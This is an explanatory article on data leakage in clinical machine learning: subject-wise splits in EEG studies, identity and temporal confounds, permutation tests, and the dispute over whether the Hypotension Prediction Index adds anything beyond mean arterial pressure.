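Li and colleagues distinguish tasks in which each person has one label, such as the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, from tasks in which each person passes through several states, such as seizure detection. A model can infer the label from a person's identity only in the first kind of task. But seizures differ between people, so a model trained on one patient's seizures may miss another's. A seizure detector for new patients therefore needs a subject-wise split as well. If the detector is for patients who have already supplied labelled recordings, researchers can test it on the same people, provided that they don't split any session, block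 or seizure between the training and test data.

Any processing step that calculates something from several people's data must use only the people in the training set. This applies to scaling the signals, filling in missing values, choosing features and tuning the model's settings. Suppose researchers calculate 10,000 features for each of 40 people, and every feature is high or low at random. By chance, about 11 features will agree with the diagnosis in at least 30 of the 40 people. If the researchers select those features before splitting the data, the people in the test set will have influenced the selection, and a model based on those features will seem to work on the test set.

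In *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG*, Ugail, Howard and colleagues (2026) filtered and cut each recording separately, which cannot transfer information between people. Scaling and filling gaps can transfer information if the values they use are calculated from everyone's data, so the researchers calculated those values from the people in the training set alone and applied them unchanged to the people in the test set.

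Ugail and colleagues also found that their dataset, which is public and widely used, gave some different people the same identifier. Labels such as "S1" and "S7" appeared in the folders for both patients and healthy controls. The researchers added the diagnosis to each label, such as "MDD_S1" for a patient with major depressive disorder, and ended up with 31 patients and 25 controls.

Ugail and colleagues describe the reused identifiers as a form of leakage, but their effect depends on how the data are used. Splitting by the original identifier puts both people called S1 on the same side of the split, which by itself leaks nothing. However, any result that averages over a person's segments is spoiled, because the average mixes a patient with a control. Giving one person two identifiers can cause leakage, because that person can end up in both the training and test sets. Ugail and colleagues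 do not report how much the reused identifiers changed earlier results.

With corrected identifiers and a subject-wise split, their best model still reached a balanced accuracy of 93.5%, so a proper split doesn't always reduce scores to near chance. But each test group had only about 13 people, so one more error would have lowered the balanced accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points.

### How far the scores fall

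In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) measured the effect directly by testing two published network designs, unchanged, with both kinds of split.

Researchers trained a network to recognise Alzheimer's disease using recordings from a memory clinic. The participants were 49 people with dementia due to Alzheimer's and 49 who complained of memory problems but showed no measurable impairment. Each person rested for five minutes with eyes open, and the researchers cut the recordings into two-second segments. The network classified 99.8% of the test segments correctly with a segment-wise split but only 53.0% (95% confidence interval 43.1 to 64.8%) with a subject-wise split, which is no better than guessing.

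The other network detected seizures in recordings from 14 people with epilepsy. Its accuracy fell from 79.1% to 65.1%. Brookshire and colleagues say the fall was smaller because every patient supplied both seizure and non-seizure segments, so the network could not succeed by recognising the patient. It could still benefit from seeing other segments of the same seizure during training, or from learning what seizures look like in that patient.

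Brookshire and colleagues then examined 63 studies published since 2018 that used deep networks to detect neurological or psychiatric conditions from EEG. Only 17 (27%) clearly kept each person on one side of the split. Of the others, 39 split by segment, three used both methods and four did not give enough detail. The 39 may be somewhat too high, because they counted a study as segment-wise if it described cutting up the recordings but did not mention splitting by person. They also included studies that trained a separate model for each patient, which can be legitimate if doctors would use the model that way.

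*The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison so far, with more than 100,000 trained models. It covers four network designs, two disease tasks and one movement task. With segment-wise splits, three of the four designs came close to 100% on both disease tasks. With subject-wise splits, the best design reached a median balanced accuracy of 85.4% for Parkinson's disease and 58.1% for telling apart Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia and healthy ageing, where guessing gives 33%. Scores fell much less on the movement task, in which every participant moved, or imagined moving, each fist.

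The Parkinson's result is encouraging because knowing which dataset a person came from would barely help a model predict the diagnosis. The researchers pooled two datasets with nearly the same proportion of patients, 15 of 31 people in one and 25 of 50 in the other.

Del Pup and colleagues also examined a less obvious leak. While a network trains, researchers usually track its performance on a separate validation group of people and keep the version that does best. Many studies report the score on that same group. The people in it don't appear in the training data, but the researchers chose the network because it did well on them. The remedy is to report the score on a third group that plays no part in training or in choosing the version.

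Validating on the test person can change which network looks best. Del Pup and colleagues tested people one at a time and calculated the share of each person's segments that the network classified correctly. When they also used the test person for validation, the median for Parkinson's disease was 100% for DeepConvNet, a fairly large network, and 99.4% for ShallowConvNet, the smallest. When they used different people for validation and testing, the medians fell to about 82% for DeepConvNet and 88% for ShallowConvNet.

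Even with a separate test group, researchers can inflate a model's score by choosing the validation people who give the best result. Del Pup and colleagues found that DeepConvNet's median on the Alzheimer's task was about 52% when they took a typical result for each test person, but 99% when they picked the most favourable validation person each time. Researchers should therefore repeat the procedure with different validation groups and report all the results. For datasets of more than 50 people, Del Pup and colleagues recommend ten test groups with ten validation splits each, which means training the network 100 times.

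### ADHD and Parkinson's disease in 2026

Two later studies compared the splits on a public dataset of 121 children, 61 of whom had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Geethapriya and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, tested three models on hand-made features, namely the strength of the signal in five frequency bands at each of 19 electrodes. They also trained three networks on the raw signal:

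| Model | Input | Accuracy, segment-wise | Accuracy, subject-wise | AUROC, subject-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Hand-made features | 73.8% | 59.9% | 0.63 |
| Random forest | Hand-made features | 86.3% | 65.1% | 0.70 |
| Support vector machine | Hand-made features | 90.0% | 65.6% | 0.72 |
| Recurrent network | Raw signal | 65.3% | 61.6% | 0.63 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | Raw signal | 72.5% | 65.7% | 0.74 |
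| Small convolutional network | Raw signal | 75.2% | 72.7% | 0.72 |

The support vector machine, which separates the two classes with a boundary, lost 24.4 percentage points, while the small convolutional network lost 2.5. Geethapriya and Pattabiraman conclude that hand-designed spectral features are highly vulnerable to identity leakage and that convolutional networks generalise across people. They suggest that the strength of a frequency band reflects stable traits such as skull thickness, whereas a convolutional network responds more to brief changes in the signal.

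The results support the warning about hand-made features better than they support the claim about networks. On new children, the support vector machine and the small network both had an AUROC of 0.72, so they ranked the segments about equally well. The network's higher accuracy depended on the classification threshold. At the threshold used, the network recognised 88% of the segments from children with ADHD but only 53% of those from the other children.

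Raw input doesn't protect a network from identity confounding either. Brookshire and colleagues used a convolutional network on raw EEG for Alzheimer's disease, and it had the largest drop of all. Something else must have kept the small network from memorising the children, perhaps tuning it on a validation group of separate children. A small gap between the two splits also doesn't by itself make a network good. The recurrent network lost only 3.7 points but was among the worst on new children.

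In *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, Aggul (2026) used data from the same 121 children and a second dataset of 149 adults, 100 of whom had Parkinson's disease. Aggul trained a random forest on 252 hand-made features from each two-second segment. When it was tested on people left out of training, its balanced accuracy fell from 95.6% to 61.0% for ADHD and from 92.0% to 56.2% for Parkinson's disease. The ADHD results of the two studies aren't independent evidence because both used the same children. But the drop in the Parkinson's data, recorded from adults at rest with a different system, shows that the problem isn't limited to the ADHD dataset.

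Aggul's segments overlapped by half, as they do in many studies. A segment-wise split is especially misleading when segments overlap, because part of a test segment can also appear in a training segment.

The same study shows that the extra segments add little precision. Aggul's best network for ADHD had a balanced accuracy of 73.4% on new children, with a confidence interval from 65.6 to 80.4%. If the 15,014 segments in the data had been independent, the interval would have extended less than one percentage point to either side. Aggul calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing whole children at random, which correctly treats the sample as 121 children.

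### The dispute over phones and wearable sensors

The argument about splits began before these EEG studies, with data from smartphones and wearable sensors. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argued in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* that the test should imitate the intended use. They call the segment-wise split "record-wise" because each short stretch of sensor data produces one record.

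Their simplest example has four people and one measurement, walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed hardly separates the groups, and a model tested with a subject-wise split is roughly 50% accurate. But if each person supplies ten records and the split is record-wise, the model can learn that anyone who walks at exactly 0.4 metres per second is healthy, and its accuracy rises to 100%.

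Saeb and colleagues then used real phone data from 30 people who sat, stood, lay down, walked, and went up and down stairs. Each person did every activity, so identity alone could not reveal the activity. With a record-wise split, a random forest had an error rate of about 2%, even with data from only two people. With a subject-wise split, the error rate was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% when the model was trained on 29 people and tested on the remaining one.

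They also simulated data in which they knew the truth. Leaving out a small noise term, each measurement had the form

measurement = a × disease + b × person + c × record,

where "disease" is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, "person" is a random value that stays the same in all of someone's records, and "record" is a random value that changes every time. Increasing b makes people easier to recognise and the disease harder to see. With few people, this greatly raised the subject-wise error but not the record-wise error. Saeb and colleagues then tested the models on ten new simulated people. The subject-wise estimate was much closer to the error on these people, and the gap between the two methods shrank as the number of people in the dataset grew.

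In a review of 62 studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors, 28 used record-wise splits. The median error was 5.6% in the record-wise studies and 13.0% in the subject-wise ones. The studies had different tasks, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

Max Little, a mathematician who had reviewed the paper, disagreed with its advice. His objections appear with the views of a second reviewer, Gaël Varoquaux, and a reply from Saeb's team in Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. Little accepts that models can learn identity instead of disease. He doubts that changing the split is the right response, for three main reasons:

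- Ordinary cross-validation assumes that the training and test data have the same distribution. If each person's measurements form a separate cluster, a subject-wise split breaks this assumption. In a set of Parkinson's speech recordings, he found that one feature had a different distribution in every person than in the rest of the group.
- Leaving out a person may remove part of the pattern that the model needs. The subject-wise score may then be too low, instead of the record-wise score being too high.
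- A subject-wise split leaves other confounds in place. If all the healthy people are younger than the patients, a model can detect age and still do well on new people.

Saeb's team replied that a record-wise test on a small group would let a model diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. They also pointed out that a model's training data doesn't include new patients, a situation that a subject-wise split imitates.

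For diagnosing new people, Saeb's team has the better argument. The mismatch Little describes is real, but doctors will meet it with every new patient, so a test should include it. Later evidence also makes his alternative explanation unlikely as a general account. In the Alzheimer's experiment by Brookshire and colleagues, the network still trained on about 88 people in each round, and leaving out ten others can hardly explain the fall from 99.8% to 53.0%. In a preliminary analysis that held out a further set of people, Del Pup and colleagues found that the segment-wise score was too high, and so was the subject-wise score when the same people were used for validation and testing.

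Little's second point does matter when a study is small. In the phone data, the subject-wise error fell from 27% to 7% as the model learned from more people. The 27% figure is fair for a model trained on one person, but it is a poor estimate of what the method could achieve with a larger group.

A good subject-wise score rules out the recognition of individuals, but not other confounds. In the Alzheimer's data that Brookshire and colleagues used, the patients were on average ten years older than the comparison group. If the network had done well on new people, it might have been detecting age rather than disease.

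Varoquaux takes a position between the two. He agrees that a model for new patients must be tested on new people, but says a model that follows a known patient may use that patient's past data, provided the test data come from a later time. Saeb's team adds that a random record-wise split is wrong even for such a model, because it lets the model train on data recorded after the test data. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (Razmara, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends testing general models across people and personal models within the same person.

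Varoquaux also warns against testing one person at a time, because a single case gives a poor measure of the error. He recommends testing on 10 to 20% of the data and repeating the split many times. Del Pup and colleagues, however, recommend testing one person at a time in datasets of up to 50 people, where a larger test group would still be unrepresentative and would leave fewer people for training. Neither choice makes a small study precise, and researchers can reasonably use either if they report how much the results vary between people.

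### A test for identity confounding

If a published model has only a segment-wise score, readers may need to estimate how much of that score could come from recognising people. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*. They used health data that people had recorded repeatedly, including voice recordings and motor tasks such as those people with Parkinson's disease can perform on a phone.

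Their permutation test works as follows, using the earlier example of 40 people:

1. Shuffle the 40 diagnoses among the people, so that all 100 segments from one person receive the same new label.
2. Train and test the model on these labels with the same segment-wise split as before.
3. Repeat this many times and look at the distribution of the accuracies.

Shuffling the diagnoses between people breaks the link between the signal and the disease but leaves each person with a single label, so on average the model can beat 50% only by recognising people. If it reaches 95% with the real diagnoses and 93% with shuffled ones, recognition alone could account for nearly the whole score. If the shuffled labels give about 50%, the model has not learned to use identity. The labels must be shuffled by person, because shuffling them by segment would also break the link between person and label, and accuracy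 would fall to 50% whether or not the model could recognise anyone.

*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* applies the permutation test to recordings of children's movements. The researchers first trained classifiers to identify the child instead of the diagnosis, and with a record-wise split these were right every time. This showed only that the recordings contain enough information to identify the child. The permutation test then confirmed identity confounding, using shuffled labels to measure how well a classifier can do on the diagnostic task by using identity.

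The test is most useful for judging an old result or explaining why a score fell. It does not show how well a model would do on new people. Anyone who has the data and the identifiers can also repeat the evaluation with a subject-wise split.

### Time as a shortcut

Recordings change over time even when the person and the equipment stay the same. Razmara and colleagues describe how sweat produces slow voltage drifts in the EEG, which tend to build up during a session. If one class comes mostly from the beginning of a session and the other from later, a model can use the drift to tell them apart.

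In the seizure data used by Brookshire and colleagues, a segment's class is related to when it was recorded. To balance the classes, the researchers took non-seizure segments from the beginning of each patient's recordings, while seizures could occur at any point. A subject-wise split cannot remove this cue if different patients' recordings change over time in similar ways. Taking non-seizure segments from throughout the recordings would have been safer.

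The best-known dispute about splitting by time concerns experiments in which a network was trained to classify the objects in pictures from the EEG of people looking at them. Spampinato and colleagues reported high accuracy, but they had shown all the pictures of one class in a single block and then split the pictures at random. Every test picture therefore came from a block that had also supplied many training pictures, so a network could succeed by recognising the block from the state of the recording at that time.

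*Training on the test set?* (2018) reports several experiments meant to distinguish the two explanations. The critics could not reproduce the result with a rapid-event design, in which successive pictures come from different classes. When they kept each block whole, so that no test picture shared a block with a training picture, accuracy fell to chance. They also gave each block a label unrelated to its pictures. The network still predicted these labels almost perfectly, although it could only have inferred them from the time of the recording.

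The critics traced part of the problem to very slow components of the signal, which the original researchers had not filtered out. Filtering them out would weaken the cue, but keeping each block whole when splitting the data tests whether any of it remains.

*Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) replies to the critics and defends block designs. It argues that showing similar pictures together strengthens the brain's response relative to the noise, that the rapid design suppresses the response a classifier needs, and that the signal stays correlated for only a few seconds, not minutes. The paper also repeats the critics' test with meaningless block labels in its own experiment. These labels inflated accuracy by less than 10%, compared with about 50% in the critics' data.

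The reply gives good reason to think that the size of the bias varies between experiments, and a reasonable explanation of why a rapid design might fail even if the EEG does contain information about the pictures. But it does not show that the original test was valid. When training and test pictures come from the same block, many test pictures appear just before or after a training picture, so a correlation lasting a few seconds is enough to cause leakage. A stronger brain response should also help a network classify new blocks of the same class, but the critics found only chance performance on blocks left out of training.

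Researchers who want to hold out whole blocks for testing need to plan for this before recording. If each class appears in only one block per person, holding out that block removes every example of the class from that person's training data. Each class therefore needs several blocks, spread over the session in varying order.

A similar problem arises in research on auditory attention, where a listener hears two people speaking at once and a model has to work out from the EEG which speaker the listener is attending to. If the listener attends to the speaker on the left for a whole trial of several minutes, every segment of that trial has the same label. When researchers shuffle the segments before splitting them into training and test sets, a model can label the test segments by recognising the trial they came from instead of the direction of attention. Researchers can prevent this by keeping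 all segments of a trial in the same set.

Eye movements can provide another cue, and splitting the data by trial or person will not remove it. A listener may look towards the speaker they are attending to. Razmara and colleagues explain that the eye acts as an electrical dipole, with a positive and a negative end, so sideways eye movements appear in the EEG, most clearly at electrodes near the temples. A model could learn to detect where listeners are looking, do well on new trials and new people, and fail when someone listens to one speaker while looking at the other. Researchers can test for this by including trials in which listeners look at the speaker they are ignoring, and scoring those trials separately.

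## Comparing the model with the simplest measurement it could be copying

A model can do well on new people while doing little more than reproducing a measurement that doctors already have. To check for this, researchers run the simplest plausible predictor on the same cases and compare the scores. This baseline estimates how much a model could gain from one obvious property of the signal, such as the heart rate or the current blood pressure, whereas the metadata-only baseline described earlier estimates the gain from knowing where a recording came from.

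The comparison is fair only if both predictors are tested on the same patients, at the same times and with the same definition of the outcome. If the model's alarm sounds only after a reading has persisted for a set time, the simple alarm should use the same delay. The model should be judged by the difference between the two scores. An AUROC of 0.92 is a large improvement if the simple measurement reaches 0.70, but no improvement if it reaches 0.93.

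### The Hypotension Prediction Index

During surgery, anaesthetists watch mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average blood pressure over a heartbeat. Patients who spend longer below about 65 mmHg have more kidney and heart injuries afterwards, although it is uncertain how much of this harm the low pressure causes. The Hypotension Prediction Index, a monitor function authorised in the United States and sold by Edwards Lifesciences, is meant to warn of hypotension before it happens. It defines hypotension as a MAP below 65 mmHg for at least one minute.

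The monitor takes the arterial pressure wave from a catheter in the wrist or a cuff on the finger. A logistic regression converts a weighted sum of 23 features of the wave into a number from 0 to 100. A higher number means hypotension is more likely, and the alarm usually sounds at 85. The developers chose the 23 features from 3,022 individual features and about 2.6 million combinations, but have not published the list.

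In 2018, the Hypotension Prediction Index's developers reported an AUROC of 0.95 for predicting hypotension five minutes ahead in patients outside the training data. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, found it hard to believe that, at some threshold, the index had a sensitivity above 60% and a specificity of about 100%. This meant that it flagged more than 60% of hypotensive events with almost no false alarms, even though a surgeon's next move can change the blood pressure.

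Enevoldsen and Vistisen traced the likely cause to the way the developers had chosen their examples:

- For an event, they took the reading 5, 10 or 15 minutes before hypotension began, whatever the MAP was at that moment.
- For a non-event, they looked for 30 minutes in which every MAP reading was above 75, at least 20 minutes away from any hypotension, and took the reading in the middle.

Every non-event therefore had a MAP above 75. The data excluded any patient whose pressure dipped to 70 and then recovered to 80, although a useful warning system should not raise an alarm for such a patient. In the selected data, a MAP below 75 always meant that hypotension was coming. Enevoldsen and Vistisen compare this to removing everyone under 60 years old from the non-events, after which a model could predict hypotension for every patient under 60 and always be right.

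This is selection bias, in which the way cases enter a dataset distorts the relationship between predictor and outcome. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* (Michard, Mulder and colleagues, 2025) also classes it as data leakage, because the developers used the outcome to decide which inputs the model would receive. A subject-wise split doesn't help, since the same selection rule applies to both the training and test sets.

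### How deleting the hard cases raises the score

Enevoldsen and Vistisen used simulated data to demonstrate the effect, and a similar calculation works with round numbers. Suppose the MAP before hypotensive events follows a bell curve with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 8. Before non-events, the mean is 85 and the standard deviation 10. The only predictor is the current MAP, and a lower MAP counts as a higher risk. The AUROC is the chance that a random event has a lower MAP than a random non-event:

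AUROC = Φ((85 − 75) / √(8² + 10²)) = Φ(0.78) ≈ 0.78,

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Now delete every non-event with a MAP below 75. With 1,000 events and 1,000 non-events at the start, the results are:

| | All non-events kept | Non-events below 75 deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Events with MAP below 75 | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Non-events with MAP below 75 | 159 of 1,000 | 0 of 841 |
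| Sensitivity of "MAP below 75" | 50% | 50% |
| Specificity of "MAP below 75" | 84% | 100% |
| AUROC of MAP | 0.78 | 0.88 |

After the deletion, the 500 events with a MAP below 75 rank as riskier than every remaining non-event. The other 500 events rank as riskier than about 75% of the remaining non-events. Averaging 100% and 75% gives the new AUROC of about 0.88. MAP predicts no better than before, and the whole improvement comes from removing the cases it got wrong.

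The real rule was stricter than this example because it required the MAP to stay above 75 for the full half hour. It therefore also tended to exclude patients whose pressure hovered just above 75, who are the next hardest to classify.

The rule may have damaged the model as well as the test. If a MAP below 75 predicts hypotension perfectly in the training data, any other feature can only make the prediction worse in that range. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suspect that the model therefore learned to rely almost entirely on MAP and to ignore any other information in the pressure wave. If they are right, the model learned to detect pressure that was already fairly low, although its makers wanted it to predict a fall. MAP does help to predict hypotension in real patients, but the near certainty below 75 exists only in the selected data.

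### Why the problem took years to come to light

The developers compared their index with a simple predictor, the change in MAP over the previous few minutes. This is a weak comparison because a 10 mmHg fall is usually harmless from 110 but may not be from 80. In later studies, the AUROC for the three-minute change in MAP was only 0.55 to 0.66.

A better baseline already existed from the 2009 PhysioNet Challenge, which asked teams to forecast long episodes of low blood pressure in intensive care. *Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction* (Mukkamala, Schnetz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winners simply used the mean arterial pressure (MAP) from shortly before the forecast period and reached a sensitivity and specificity of about 80%.

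Enevoldsen and Vistisen knew of eight validation studies published after the developers' paper. Three used the same selection rule. Three others had the same suspiciously high specificity, but the researchers did not explain exactly how they chose non-events. Ranucci and colleagues took readings five to seven minutes before both events and non-events, which avoids the bias, and found an AUROC of only 0.768. That figure may be more realistic, but it is based on only 77 hypotensive events, and they did not calculate a score for MAP.

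Only one of the eight compared the index with the current MAP. Davies, Vistisen and colleagues (2020), in *Ability of an Arterial Waveform Analysis-Derived Hypotension Prediction Index*, analysed 255 patients who had major surgery at two hospitals. Five minutes before an event, the index had an AUROC of 0.926 and MAP had 0.807. At 15 minutes the gap was wider, 0.879 against 0.722. At face value, this is good evidence that the index adds a lot, but Enevoldsen and Vistisen noticed that only the index's curve had the pattern of very high specificity. If both predictors had been tested on the same selected cases, the curve for MAP should have had it too. The paper does not describe the selection in enough detail to explain the difference. Vistisen co-authored the 2020 study before he became one of the index's main critics.

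### The same cases for both predictors

Two more comparisons, both from 2024, took readings as they came and then looked at whether hypotension followed, as an anaesthetist would have to. This keeps patients whose MAP dips and recovers in the analysis.

One came from the manufacturer's side. Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, pooled nine earlier studies with 2,022 patients, about 4.2 million readings and 24,654 hypotensive events. Five of the 14 authors were employees of Edwards. The other comparison, by Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues, in *The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, followed 100 patients. The table gives the AUROC for hypotension five minutes ahead, or within the next five minutes:

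| Study | Patients | Index | Current MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues, 2020 | 255 | 0.926 | 0.807 |
| Davies and colleagues, 2024 | 2,022 | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| Mulder and colleagues, 2024 | 100 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The advantage of 0.12 in the 2020 study had disappeared. Mulder and colleagues also found that an alarm set at a MAP of 73 agreed with the index alarm 97% of the time. Hypotension followed 31.9% of index alarms and 32.9% of MAP alarms set at 72. Michard and colleagues reported that the rank correlation between the index and MAP in these 100 patients was negative, with a magnitude of 0.99. If the magnitude were 1, sorting the readings by MAP would exactly reverse their order by the index. The AUROC depends only on how a predictor ranks the readings, so two predictors that rank them by risk in nearly the same order must have nearly the same AUROC.

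The index scored well in all three studies, so its AUROC alone could not show whether it was copying a simpler measurement. Scores from different designs are also hard to compare. A forward analysis includes long stretches in which the pressure stays far above 65. These are easy to predict and raise the AUROC of any sensible predictor, which may partly explain why the index scores 0.92 in the reanalysis but 0.77 in the study by Ranucci and colleagues.

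### The manufacturer's defence

In a 2024 reanalysis, Davies and colleagues responded to the charge of selection bias by repeating the original backward method on the pooled data and comparing it with the forward method. For patients with an arterial catheter, the AUROC of the index fell only from 0.957 to 0.923 at five minutes, and hardly at all at 10 and 15 minutes. They conclude that the index predicts hypotension accurately with either method. They also defend leaving out pressures between 65 and 75 as a grey zone, arguing that doctors often can't say whether such a pressure is harmful and that many medical tests have a similar zone of uncertainty.

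They deny that the index copies mean arterial pressure (MAP). None of its 23 features is the mean, systolic or diastolic pressure itself, and no single feature dominates. At a MAP of 75, the index ranged from 7 to 98, so it had not simply learned that a pressure around 75 means hypotension. MAP explained 77% of the variation in the index, leaving 23% unexplained.

Davies and colleagues regard MAP's high score as a statistical triviality. A pressure falling to 65 has to pass through 70 and 67, and any slowly changing quantity will predict its own near future in the same way. In their data, the current heart rate predicted a heart rate below 60 ten minutes later with an AUROC of 0.973. They also warn against acting on MAP alone. In patients with a catheter, only 18% of readings of 72 were followed by hypotension within 15 minutes, so treating every patient at 72 would usually be unnecessary.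 When they counted how many cases each predictor classified correctly, the index was ahead of MAP by 7.6%, or by 45% if avoiding a false alarm counted ten times as much as catching an event.

Some of this is convincing. In the reanalysis, the selection rule inflated the AUROC by a few hundredths in these patients, much less than critics might have expected. The range from 7 to 98 also rules out the simplest criticism, that the index is a fixed function of MAP.

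The rest of the defence does not show that the index adds anything. A model can reproduce MAP without taking it as an input, because many features of a pressure wave rise and fall with its average. Mukkamala and colleagues point out that the index uses the same 23 features for the wave in the wrist artery and the wave in the finger, although the two have very different shapes within each beat. They share mainly the pressure level. The 77% figure is also closer to the correlation of 0.99 than it seems, because the relationship between MAP and the index is curved. A straight-line measure of fit understates a tight curve, whereas a rank correlation does not.

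The argument that MAP trivially predicts itself also applies to the index. The index is computed from the same pressure wave and predicts the same MAP, so it also benefits from how slowly MAP changes. If an AUROC of 0.932 for MAP is trivial, then an AUROC of 0.923 for the index can't be evidence that it captures more about the circulation than MAP does.

The 18% figure has a different flaw. It applies only to readings of exactly 72, but an alarm set at 72 also sounds when the pressure drops straight to 66, where hypotension is much more likely. The fair comparison is between the two alarms, and Mulder and colleagues found almost no difference between them. Counts of correct classifications also depend on the threshold chosen for each predictor. In the recent comparisons that Michard and colleagues reviewed, the two predictors' curves of sensitivity against specificity coincided. An anaesthetist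 who wants the index's lower rate of false alarms could therefore get it by lowering the MAP threshold slightly.

*The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension* (Vistisen and Enevoldsen, 2024) concludes that the index needs new validation or complete redevelopment before it can offer more than a free MAP alarm set between 70 and 75. The paper also discusses an erratum that withdrew the main conclusion of a published validation study of the index.

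Redevelopment might be worthwhile, since these results are about one model, not all the information in a pressure wave. Mukkamala and colleagues found two studies in which the shape of the wave added modest value beyond the pressure levels. In another study, using recent averages and the variability of MAP raised the AUROC by about 10% compared with using the current MAP alone.

### Matching the alarm rules

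An AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a monitor's alarm uses only one. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, therefore compared alarms based on the index with alarms based on mean arterial pressure. The 91 patients, who had surgery at an Amsterdam hospital, had 448 hypotensive events in about 350 hours of recording. The anaesthetists could not see the index, which matters because responding to an alarm may prevent the hypotension and make a correct alarm look false.

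The monitor has two kinds of index alarm. One sounds as soon as the index reaches 85, and the other opens a warning on the screen once the index has stayed there for 40 seconds. An ordinary MAP alarm has no such delay. Rellum and colleagues counted an alarm as correct only if it remained active until hypotension began:

| Alarm | Average warning | Events missed | Alarms followed by hypotension |
|---|---|---|---|
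| Index at 85 or more | 2.4 minutes | 1.1% | 31% |
| Index at 85 or more for 40 seconds | 2.6 minutes | 1.1% | 56% |
| MAP below 70 | 1.8 minutes | 1.4% | 32% |
| MAP below 72 | 2.2 minutes | 0.8% | 27% |
| MAP below 75 | 3.5 minutes | 3.0% | 20% |

Most of the index's apparent advantage over ordinary MAP alarms came from waiting 40 seconds before showing a warning, which filters out brief dips, and not from its 23 features. 56% of its on-screen warnings were correct, against 32% at best for the ordinary alarms. When Rellum and colleagues made the MAP alarm at 72 mmHg wait 40 seconds as well, 50% of its alarms were correct. This delayed alarm missed 0.5% of the events and gave the same amount of warning as the index.

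A difference of five or six percentage points remains. The published confidence intervals are only about ±0.2 points, which seems far too narrow for 91 patients and 448 events. Chance could easily account for several points, so these data can't show whether the index still has a small advantage.

Rellum and colleagues are more favourable to the index than this comparison might suggest. They prefer its on-screen warning to the MAP alarms that hospitals can use now, because it causes fewer false alarms, and they note that nobody has tested a delayed MAP alarm in a trial. They also reject the method that Enevoldsen and Vistisen proposed, which checks the index at a fixed time before each event and non-event. They consider it unreasonable to expect signs exactly five or ten minutes ahead, because the signs that the index detects build up gradually. Three of the researchers had also worked on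 the manufacturer's reanalysis, which makes hostility to the product a less likely explanation for the near tie.

The average warning of about two and a half minutes is much shorter than the 5, 10 or 15 minutes in the validation studies. In the forward analysis by Davies and colleagues, a "15-minute" prediction counts as correct if hypotension occurs at any time in the next 15 minutes, even soon after the prediction. Readers should check whether such a figure describes the length of the search window or the time doctors actually have.

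### Whether the alarm helps patients

A predictor that adds no information beyond MAP can still reduce hypotension if it makes anaesthetists act sooner. Several small trials found such a reduction. Mukkamala and colleagues describe a trial of about 50 patients having hip replacements, where the median number of hypotensive episodes was zero with the index and five without it. In another trial, the median time spent in hypotension was 8 minutes with the index and 33 minutes with standard care. A third trial, of 214 patients, found no difference, but the anaesthetists acted on only about half of the alarms.

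The meta-analysis *Predictive ability of hypotension prediction index and machine learning methods* combined nine studies with 364 patients in each group. It measured hypotension by both how far blood pressure fell below 65 mmHg and how long it stayed there. Patients whose care followed the index had 0.57 standard deviations less hypotension (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.86). This is a moderate effect and is unlikely to be due to chance.

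However, the trials do not test whether the index predicts hypotension better than MAP. In the index group, the alarm typically sounded when MAP was about 73, and staff often had a treatment protocol to follow. In the other group, the MAP alarm was often set at 65, when hypotension had already begun. Enevoldsen and Vistisen point out that the earlier alarm and the protocol could explain the whole benefit, and suggest that a MAP alarm at 75 might work as well.

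Earlier treatment also has drawbacks. Michard and colleagues estimate that one to two thirds of the index's alarms are false, so some patients will receive fluids or drugs for a fall in blood pressure that was never going to happen. In one of the trials, patients in the index group spent more time with high blood pressure, which suggests that doctors were overtreating them.

Less hypotension does not necessarily mean fewer injuries, either. Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025), in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, tested this in 917 patients at 28 hospitals, 27 in Spain and one in Jordan. Edwards supplied no products and had no role in running the trial or analysing the data. In the index group, anaesthetists followed a treatment protocol whenever the index rose above 80, while in the other group they managed blood pressure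 as usual.

| Outcome | Index group | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 28 of 459 (6.1%) | 32 of 458 (7.0%) |
| Any complication within 30 days | 146 (31.9%) | 136 (29.7%) |
| Death within 30 days | 5 (1.1%) | 4 (0.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The risk ratio for kidney injury was 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.49, so the results are compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in risk to a 49% increase. The researchers did not record blood pressure during the operations or check whether staff followed the protocol, so it is unclear whether the index failed to reduce hypotension or reduced it without protecting the kidneys.

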